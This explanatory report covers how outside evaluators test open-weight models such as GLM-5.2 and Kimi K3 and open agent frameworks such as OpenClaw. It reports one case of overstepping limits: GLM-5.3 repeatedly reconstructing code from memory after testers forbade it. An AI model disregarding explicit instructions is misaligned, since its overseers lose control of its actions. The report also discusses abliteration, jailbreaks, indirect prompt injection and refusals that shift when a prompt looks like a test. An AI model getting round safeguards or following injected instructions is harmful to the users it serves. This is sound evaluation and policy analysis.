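# Evaluating open-weight AI models and open agent frameworks: what can be checked and who verifies it

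## What is released when a model or an agent framework is open

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers, hundreds of billions in a large model, that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and change it. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers its developer controls, and users can only send it text and receive text back. Government institutes, universities, security firms and individual researchers test both kinds of model to find out what they can do and how safely they behave. Open weights complicate those tests because people may later run a copy that differs from the one the evaluator tested. Agent frameworks are the software that lets a model use tools, keep memory and act over many steps. When their code is open, they complicate testing in the same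 way, and in other ways too.

### From the download to the altered copy

One example is GLM-5.2, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). It was published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on June 16, 2026, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* catalog entry. Its MIT license lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, including commercially.

Z.ai itself published two versions, one with weights stored in a 16-bit format and the other mainly in an 8-bit format. Storing weights at lower numerical precision is called quantization, which saves memory and can slightly change the model's behavior. Z.ai's Hugging Face collection, also titled *GLM-5.2*, lists both versions at 753 billion weights, with download counters at 2.73 million and 1.69 million. Z.ai's download table in *GLM-5* gives the size as 744 billion.

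Other people then shrank the model much further. *GLM-5*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, lists sizes for the earlier model in the series of 1.65 terabytes for the full version, 241 gigabytes for a "2-bit" copy and 176 gigabytes for a "1-bit" copy. These names are approximate, since 176 gigabytes over 744 billion weights is nearly two bits per weight. Unsloth's *1-bit GLM-5.2 GGUF vs. Claude 4.8 Opus vs. GPT-5.5* reports that a 1-bit copy of GLM-5.2 ran on a single desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory at about 21.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second.

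Unsloth's *GLM-5.2 GGUF Benchmarks!* uses KL divergence to measure how close such a copy stays to the original. At each point in a text, the original model gives every possible next token x a probability P(x), and the copy gives it a probability Q(x). The divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they differ more. Unsloth judged its 4-bit and 5-bit copies "generally lossless" and the smaller ones good as well, but it was measuring its own product. A low divergence on ordinary text also doesn't show how the copy answers rare and dangerous requests, which safety evaluators care about most.

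*GLM 5.2 W4AFP8* on Hugging Face is a third party's modification of Z.ai's 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, with part of the model stored at 4 bits. The uploader tested it with only one piece of serving software, wrote that it inherits GLM-5.2's capabilities and limitations, and copied Z.ai's description of the original model unchanged. The claim of inheritance is plausible, but someone has to test the modified model to confirm it.

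Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Unlike quantization, which is meant to preserve a model's behavior, it is meant to change it, perhaps to improve the model's Finnish or its legal drafting. A model made by changing a released one is a derivative, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* distinguishes four types: quantized copies, fine-tuned models, adapters (small sets of added weights that work on top of the original) and merges of two or more models. Uploaders name the base model themselves, and the site infers the type of relationship unless they state it.

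What happens to a model's safeguards when it is released depends on where they are implemented. Model-level safeguards are in the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes two for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The company filtered the training data for hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. It then trained the model to refuse certain unsafe requests.

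A system-level safeguard is a protection around the model, such as a filter on its outputs or the monitoring of user accounts, and is not part of the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can switch it off. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, publishing a filter is still of some use because it guards against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and gives product builders a starting point.

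People can remove model-level safeguards too. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity, here mainly to remove safeguards or bring out harmful abilities. An abliterated model is a derivative changed in this way to remove its tendency to refuse requests. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

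### Open weights and open source

NVIDIA's catalog entry describes Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as open source. But Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI prefer the term "open-weight" in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), because most frontier models called "open source" come without their datasets or training pipeline. The distinction matters to evaluators because each part a developer withholds rules out some checks.

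The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition that anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Developers may withhold training data they cannot share, but they must fully describe its origin, selection, labeling and filtering.

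*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts releases into three classes according to which of 17 components they include. Class III, the lowest, includes the architecture, the final weights and documentation such as a technical report and evaluation results. Class II adds the evaluation data and the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I adds the training datasets, the code used to prepare them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Training logs are also part of Class I, but they are recommended rather than required.

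A release qualifies for a class only if its required components carry suitable licenses. White and colleagues point out that weights are data and that software licenses such as MIT were never meant for data, which leaves models like GLM-5.2 in an untested legal gray area.

Outsiders can study and modify a model released as Class III, but they cannot confirm everything its developer claims, as White and colleagues acknowledge. They may be unable to rerun the developer's tests if the evaluation code and data are missing. Without the training data, they cannot search it for the test questions, so a high score might reflect memorized answers. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI adds, in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), that nobody can study how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions if it is not released.

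Missing details also make it difficult to compare claims about safety filtering precisely. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that filtering the training data markedly reduced some models' knowledge of biological risks but was ineffective for gpt-oss. They suspect that implementation details matter, but developers often leave out how much data they filtered and how much compute they used to filter it.

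Without the training code, an evaluator can observe that a model refuses a request, but cannot repeat the training with one step left out to learn which step produced the refusal. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's internal state and performance can change abruptly even when a developer only adds more training data from similar sources. Without logs and checkpoints, an evaluator cannot tell from the final weights when a worrying ability appeared or what the developer was doing at the time.

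### What an agent framework adds

A language model generates text in response to text, and an agent framework, also called a harness or scaffold, turns some of that output into actions. OpenClaw is a well-known open-source example. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it as Warelay on November 24, 2025. It was then renamed CLAWDIS, Clawdbot and, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, Moltbot, before becoming OpenClaw on January 30, 2026. Anyone looking up early security findings needs to search under the old names.

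In February Steinberger joined OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the project would move to a foundation (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The OpenClaw Foundation is now an American non-profit with a paid team. Its stated purpose is to keep the software independent and under the MIT license. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, and OpenAI is a major donor.

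OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine. The user writes to it through a messaging app such as Signal or Telegram. OpenClaw passes the request to a language model, which may be closed (such as Claude) or open-weight, and carries out the steps the model returns. A central process, the Gateway, holds the messaging connections, the settings, and the passwords and keys to the user's other accounts.

Tools let the agent run commands or control a browser, and permissions limit which tools it may use and where. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing, which confines the agent's commands to an isolated environment, is off by default. The agent runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval. OpenClaw's developers say that default is intentional and meant for a setup with one trusted operator.

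An agent's memory consists largely of ordinary text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, written by researchers who have deployed several of these agents, describes a file named SOUL.md that sets out the agent's personality and values. The agent reads this file at the start of every session. The agents also install tools, fix bugs and write down what they learn, so an agent that has run for a month differs somewhat from the one its owner set up.

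Skills are add-ons of instructions and code that give an agent a new function. In OpenClaw, a skill is a folder with an instruction file, and the framework lists the available skills in the text that the model reads before it starts work. Users can download skills from a public registry, ClawHub. OpenClaw's *Skills* advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before using them.

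A framework affects evaluation because it changes both what the model reads and what its answers can do. Michaelov and colleagues cite many studies in which small differences in a prompt changed a model's output considerably. A test of GLM-5.2 in a plain chat window therefore gives limited information about how it behaves with a memory file, forty skills and a user's email password. Anyone can inspect OpenClaw's code, but the working agent also includes private files and a model that may be closed.

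### No recall, no lock, no view

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main closed models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and OpenAI could not recall. A developer can open a closed model later, but that decision is irreversible. The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads slows a model's spread. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Evaluators can therefore help more by finding a serious flaw in an open model before its release than after.

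Anyone can also change the model, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safeguards. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes laborious. Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. The desktop copy of GLM-5.2 weakens their argument about running such models, but retraining one remains much harder.

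The developer also cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy. CBS News reports that Anthropic found and banned accounts using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could do this because the requests passed through its own systems. Z.ai could similarly monitor requests to its own hosted service, but neither Z.ai nor outside evaluators can see how people use a copy of GLM-5.2 on a private server. Evaluators must therefore often guess which derivatives people use and for what.

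### What openness gives evaluators

Despite these difficulties, open weights have real advantages, the plainest being that a downloaded copy does not change. Michaelov and colleagues describe a test that asked models whether a number was prime. Researchers gave it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again to the June releases, and scores under the same model name differed by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them. With downloaded weights, an evaluator, or a rival who doubts the result, can rerun the same test years later.

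Hugging Face shows changes to both official GLM-5.2 repositories on July 2, sixteen days after release. Such changes may affect only the documentation, or they may affect the model itself. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model, keep a copy, and report their software and hardware, because software, hardware and the level of quantization can alter results.

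Open weights also let an evaluator test the model separately from the product built around it. A closed service may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a second model, and an outsider cannot tell which component produced an answer. With the weights, the evaluator can run the model alone and then add components one at a time.

Access to a model's internals lets an evaluator see the probability of every possible next token, which most methods for estimating a model's confidence require, and the internal activity that researchers examine to learn how the model reaches its answers. The evaluator can also modify the model, as an attacker would. For that reason, the UK AI Security Institute ranks full-access audits as one of its two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks, along with curating training data.

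A university group or a foreign regulator can begin evaluating an open-weight model on the day of release without asking permission, and the developer cannot withdraw their access if the findings are unwelcome. The remaining constraint is computing power. A group that cannot afford to run the full GLM-5.2 may test a quantized copy, but then has to show that its findings hold for the original.

### What an evaluation may answer

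An evaluation of an open release can address any of six questions, and a good answer to one may be nearly useless for another.

1. What can the model do? The answer depends on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out the best performance a model can give.
2. What could somebody make it do? Here the evaluator modifies the model first, for instance by fine-tuning it on dangerous material, and then measures the result.
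3. Do its protections last? A model may refuse every harmful request on the day of release and very few after an hour of further training.
4. What does the release add? Marginal risk is the risk beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, so this question needs a comparison as well as a test.
5. Is this copy the tested one? A file with "GLM-5.2" in its name could be either of Z.ai's versions, a stranger's 4-bit conversion or an abliterated derivative.
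6. How does the whole agent behave? One concern is agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal was reached, and that figure belongs to a particular combination of model, framework, permissions and skills.

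## How outside evaluators test a released model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives enough detail to follow one of these evaluations from the download to the final scores.

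### Getting the model to run properly

CAISI finished the assessment on July 8, 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not test the model through Z.ai's service or another company's copy, and it warns that those tests could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

Z.ai has two versions of the model, and CAISI chose the 8-bit one (known as FP8) because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for most other settings, such as how much text the model can take in and how long it reasons before answering.

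A mistake at this stage would make the model look weaker than it is. To check for one, CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had already reported scores, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and the AIME 2026 mathematics contest, and reproduced both results. This is decent evidence that the set-up had no gross error and that the 8-bit format did not seriously damage the model. But both tests consist of short-answer questions, so they provide little evidence about whether the same set-up can handle a 300-step task, or whether the 8-bit copy refuses the same requests as the 16-bit one.

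The choice of prompt can change a model's scores even when the model is installed correctly. On the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. An evaluator who hadn't read Z.ai's documentation would have reported the lower scores and had no reason to suspect the prompt.

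### Public tests and a private one

CAISI then ran nine capability benchmarks. On most tasks that require actions, it gave every model the same simple agent program and token budget, so that differences in either would not affect the ranking.

The hardest of the nine for GLM-5.2 was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable build of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. The benchmark has 16 kinds of flag, which a model captures by doing anything from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. CAISI reports the share of available flags that a model captured, which was 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Many of the flags reward partial progress, so this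 score is not the share of flaws that the model fully exploited.

The table gives six of the nine results, in percent. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview are Anthropic's models, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
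| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond but captured little more than half as many flags on ExploitBench. Good models now score so close to the ceiling on GPQA Diamond that it is nearly useless for ranking them, though it is still useful for checking that a model is installed correctly.

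The choice of benchmark can change an evaluation's conclusion even within one field. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models in tests of investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. CAISI found a larger gap when the model had to turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

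CAISI keeps PortBench, its own benchmark, private to guard against contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions or answers in training. The model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check the result. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in an earlier CAISI evaluation. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%.

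Contamination would explain why the gap is 4 points on the public test and 18 on the private one, but so would GLM-5.2 being good at repairing a few lines and poor at rebuilding a whole program. PortBench's results can't show which explanation is right, and outsiders can't read the tasks to judge for themselves.

CAISI warns that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. It is therefore reasonable to compare models within one evaluator's table, but not to compare GLM-5.2's score from CAISI with a rival's score from the rival's own launch announcement.

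### Putting the benchmarks on one scale

To get from separate percentages to an overall level, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from the testing of people. If many students sit overlapping sets of exam questions, a statistician can estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI treats models as the students. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

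p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities, so a given lead multiplies the odds by the same factor on easy and hard tasks.

CAISI sets its scale so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A 200-point lead therefore multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, about 3.16. If a rival solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and the leader's are 3.16 to 1, so the leader succeeds in 3.16/4.16 of attempts, or about 76%. If the rival solves a task 10% of the time, a leader with the same 200-point lead solves it about 26% of the time.

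CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and scored it at 800 points, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means its odds of solving a task are roughly 14 times as high, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

The method can score a model that has attempted only some of the tasks, because other models' attempts have already shown how difficult those tasks are. CAISI used it to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 32% on the hacking puzzles from a subset of them.

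A single score for "cyber capability" assumes that one ability explains all of a model's results, so it is misleading when a model does well on some kinds of task and badly on others. The security firm Irregular found this pattern when it ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 on three sets of tests. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the model's technique on short, bounded tasks was comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, where those three did better. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in and then failed to carry the attack through.

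CAISI fitted the overall scale to 15 benchmarks and 35 models, with a separate fit for cyber tasks. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's overall capability matched that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, and its cyber capability matched that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

### Filters off for some models, refusals on for all

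For its capability comparison, CAISI tested versions of the US models that the public cannot use. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had their system-level safeguards switched off so that filters would not block answers and lower the scores. Model-level safeguards stayed active on every model, including GLM-5.2. CAISI did not test abliterated versions or any other copies with their refusals removed.

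This is a sensible way to find out which developers have built the more capable model. A self-hosted GLM-5.2 has no outer filter, so if its rivals had kept theirs, the results would have reflected the filters. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, ran into a similar problem when it tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API, the interface for sending requests to its hosted model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, one of the comparison models, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

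The same design is misleading for judging misuse. A member of the public cannot get Opus 4.8 without its filters, and Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted cyber defenders, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. An attacker must choose between a filtered closed model and GLM-5.2, which mostly complies, so CAISI's table overstates how useful the US models are to an attacker. SaferAI's result supports the same conclusion.

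CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, which could have lowered its scores. They probably didn't on ExploitBench, because CAISI saw no refusals on the ten tasks it checked. But an attacker can also train the model further on hacking, and CAISI did not measure how much more capable that would make it.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

For the safeguard tests, CAISI reversed the earlier setup, running the closed models with their public filters on and GLM-5.2 without filters, as it would run on a private server.

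CAISI wrote 30 single-message requests for help with offensive cyber activity. Many cyber tasks are useful to both attackers and defenders, so it gave each request a plainly malicious or unauthorized purpose. It sent each model the requests unchanged, then again with a jailbreak (text meant to get around refusals), using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Other models graded whether each response complied fully. CAISI also counted keywords relevant to the request, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then produce nothing useful.

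GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused during the ten ExploitBench tasks, in runs of up to 300 turns. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models. The biology test did not grade accuracy, so a fluent but wrong answer counted as compliance.

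CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with cyber offense when nothing in the request is overtly malicious. However, the ExploitBench tasks differ from the 30 requests not only in their stated purpose but also in looking like an exercise. They provide a known flaw, a specially prepared build and flags to capture, which a model could treat as research or a test. If GLM-5.2 did so, its perfect compliance on these tasks overstates how readily it would help with an attack on a real company.

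The opposite error is also possible. A model may have learned to refuse requests that resemble standard safety questions but still answer the same requests in ordinary, careless wording. In either case, the refusal rate depends on how much the prompt looks like a test, which threatens the validity of the result. To measure this effect, an evaluator would have to keep the technical request the same and vary only the stated purpose and the signs of a test. CAISI did not design its two sets of tasks for that comparison.

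An average can also hide wide variation. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores models on an index where higher means safer. GLM-5.2 scored 77.26 on the baseline prompts, 78.32 on altered ones and 81.12 in agent scenarios. Its worst-case score was 57.95, about 22 points below its average. An attacker can keep rewording a request until something works, so the worst-case score is more relevant to deliberate misuse. The average is probably closer to what an ordinary user would encounter.

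CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, since they cover only misuse through prompting. Anyone with the weights can use other methods too. A low refusal rate on this test is therefore evidence of a problem, but a high one is only weak evidence that GLM-5.2 is hard to misuse.

### Hostile instructions in the agent's mail

CAISI also used its private benchmark, HijackEval, to test GLM-5.2 for agent hijacking. The benchmark gives the model tools in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hides an attacker's instructions in that material and checks whether the model carries out some or all of the attacker's task.

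CAISI started with 31 publicly available attack texts. It tried them on four attacker tasks, hiding them in emails, calendar events or documents. For each combination of task and hiding place, it picked the attack that did best on a development set, then measured that attack on a separate test set. If it had used the same set for both steps, the success rate would partly reflect a lucky choice among the 31 texts. The attack success rate against GLM-5.2 was zero.

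Real attackers adapt, so CAISI also used an automated system that searched for strong attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. This test covered only one attacker task and one hiding place, with five independent runs, so CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

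The zero result may also overstate the model's resistance, because developers can train against the same public attacks. A model that resists 31 known attack texts may still fail against a new one. The adaptive test is a better guide to what a motivated attacker would achieve, although it is smaller.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were due

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model jointly and announced their findings on July 23.

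Evaluating Kimi K3 quickly meant testing less, because the way the model was hosted limited the institutes to a few cyber tests. When CAISI evaluated the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it published its results five weeks after the release and covered software, science and mathematics as well as hacking. It also measured censorship, finding that the model's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. To gauge adoption, it compared downloads and found that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% of gpt-oss's downloads in its first month.

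*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The model did not reach the highest level, an exploit that runs any code the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models reached that level on 20 tasks on average.

The other main test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

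One of Kimi K3's ten attempts completed the whole attack, so the other nine must have averaged a little over 15 steps. That completion proves that the model can carry out the full attack, but not how reliably. If the attempts were independent, one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it a way in. The simulation has a deliberately planted route to the goal, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

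Some of the comparisons are hard to check. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment but 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9, in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, and the institutes don't explain the change. The US models compared with Kimi K3 are unnamed. They averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), which is well above the 57.2% scored by Mythos Preview, the best model in the earlier report. The institutes give Kimi K3's place on the overall cyber scale a wider margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

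### How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed

Evaluators often convert a gap in scores into months by finding the US model that performs at the same level and counting back to its release. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged that it performed like GPT-5, and so trailed by about eight months. In DeepSeek's own results, the model performed at the level of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

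Most of the disagreement is about which tests should count. Even in CAISI's table, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, by 1 to 5 points. It lost by at least 14 points on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public.

In CAISI's favor, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek selected the ones in its own report. Private tests also address the concern that a developer may have trained on public ones. But committing to benchmarks in advance doesn't ensure that the mix is right. CAISI gives five domains equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine benchmarks it ran on DeepSeek's model, so it counted as much as the three mathematics contests combined.

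The July results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract reasoning test. The two models have similar scores on the tests they share, including 41.7% and 43.8% on PortBench and 75.3% and 73.6% on SWE-Bench Verified. Yet GLM-5.2 matched a US model only six months older. Some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may come from the change of tests.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives an independent estimate of the gap, but only for hacking. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, ranging from tasks suited to a technically minded beginner to tasks that require ten years' experience. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier, and GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven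 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not at the frontier even then.

UK AISI estimates that open models lag by 4 to 7 months overall, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. It considers the network simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. Its results suggest that DeepSeek's figure of two months is too short, at least for hacking. A lag of eight months is plausible for long and unfamiliar tasks but too pessimistic for short ones.

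The cost comparison depended just as much on which model DeepSeek V4 Pro was compared with. CAISI excluded US models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on cyber tasks that both always solved, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a buyer looking for the cheapest model at that level of performance, and UK AISI's to someone deciding whether to replace Opus 4.5.

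A lag in months measures how long ago the frontier passed a certain level. The frontier may have jumped since, so the lag is also a poor guide to the current distance to the leader. UK AISI saw such a jump in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would make a similar one.

### GLM-5.3 and the results of autumn 2026

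On August 14, Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The company reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its September 17 assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. It estimated that the model was around four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

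*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. These rates are not comparable with CAISI's ExploitBench scores, because Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while CAISI counted every flag, which gives Mythos Preview a score of 57.2% instead of 14%.

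Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in that contrast because it sells a competing closed model, but Anthropic's finding on capability has outside support. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) from the news site 日本時事新聞.

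GLM-5.2 had failed Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, but GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in similar but not identical tests. In a separate test, Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for vulnerabilities in open-source code. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it reconstructed from memory, which bears on every score of this kind. When Irregular explicitly forbade reconstructing code from memory in another test, the model repeatedly did it anyway.

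A model that remembers the code may not have found the flaw by analysis, and it might do worse on software it has never seen. The flaws in ExploitBench are also public, and each new generation of models is more likely to have been trained on text about them. But memory is unlikely to explain all of GLM-5.3's improvement. In Anthropic's tests, human researchers used the model to look for unknown vulnerabilities, and in one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer.

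## Worst-case capability: what a model can do after modification

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it, but an attacker can modify a model first. OpenAI tested a modified version of gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025. One of the biology tests asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The standard gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the model scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

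Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to consider the whole range of variants people might make from a model. They regard testing with deliberately harmful fine-tuning as necessary before any open-weight release.

### The highest score within a budget

Worst-case capability is the highest score that any modification of a model can reach within a stated budget of compute, skill and data. Call the budget B, and let M(B) be the set of all modifications that somebody with that budget could make. If S(m) is the model's score after modification m, the worst-case capability is

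W(B) = max S(m), taken over every m in M(B).

Leaving the model alone counts as one of the options, so W(B) is never lower than the released model's own score.

No evaluator can try everything in M(B). M(B) includes fine-tuning the model, steering its internal activity while it runs, deleting some of its weights, merging it with other models, and combinations of these. Casper and colleagues point out that even ordinary fine-tuning has too many variants to test exhaustively, since the choice of data and settings changes the result.

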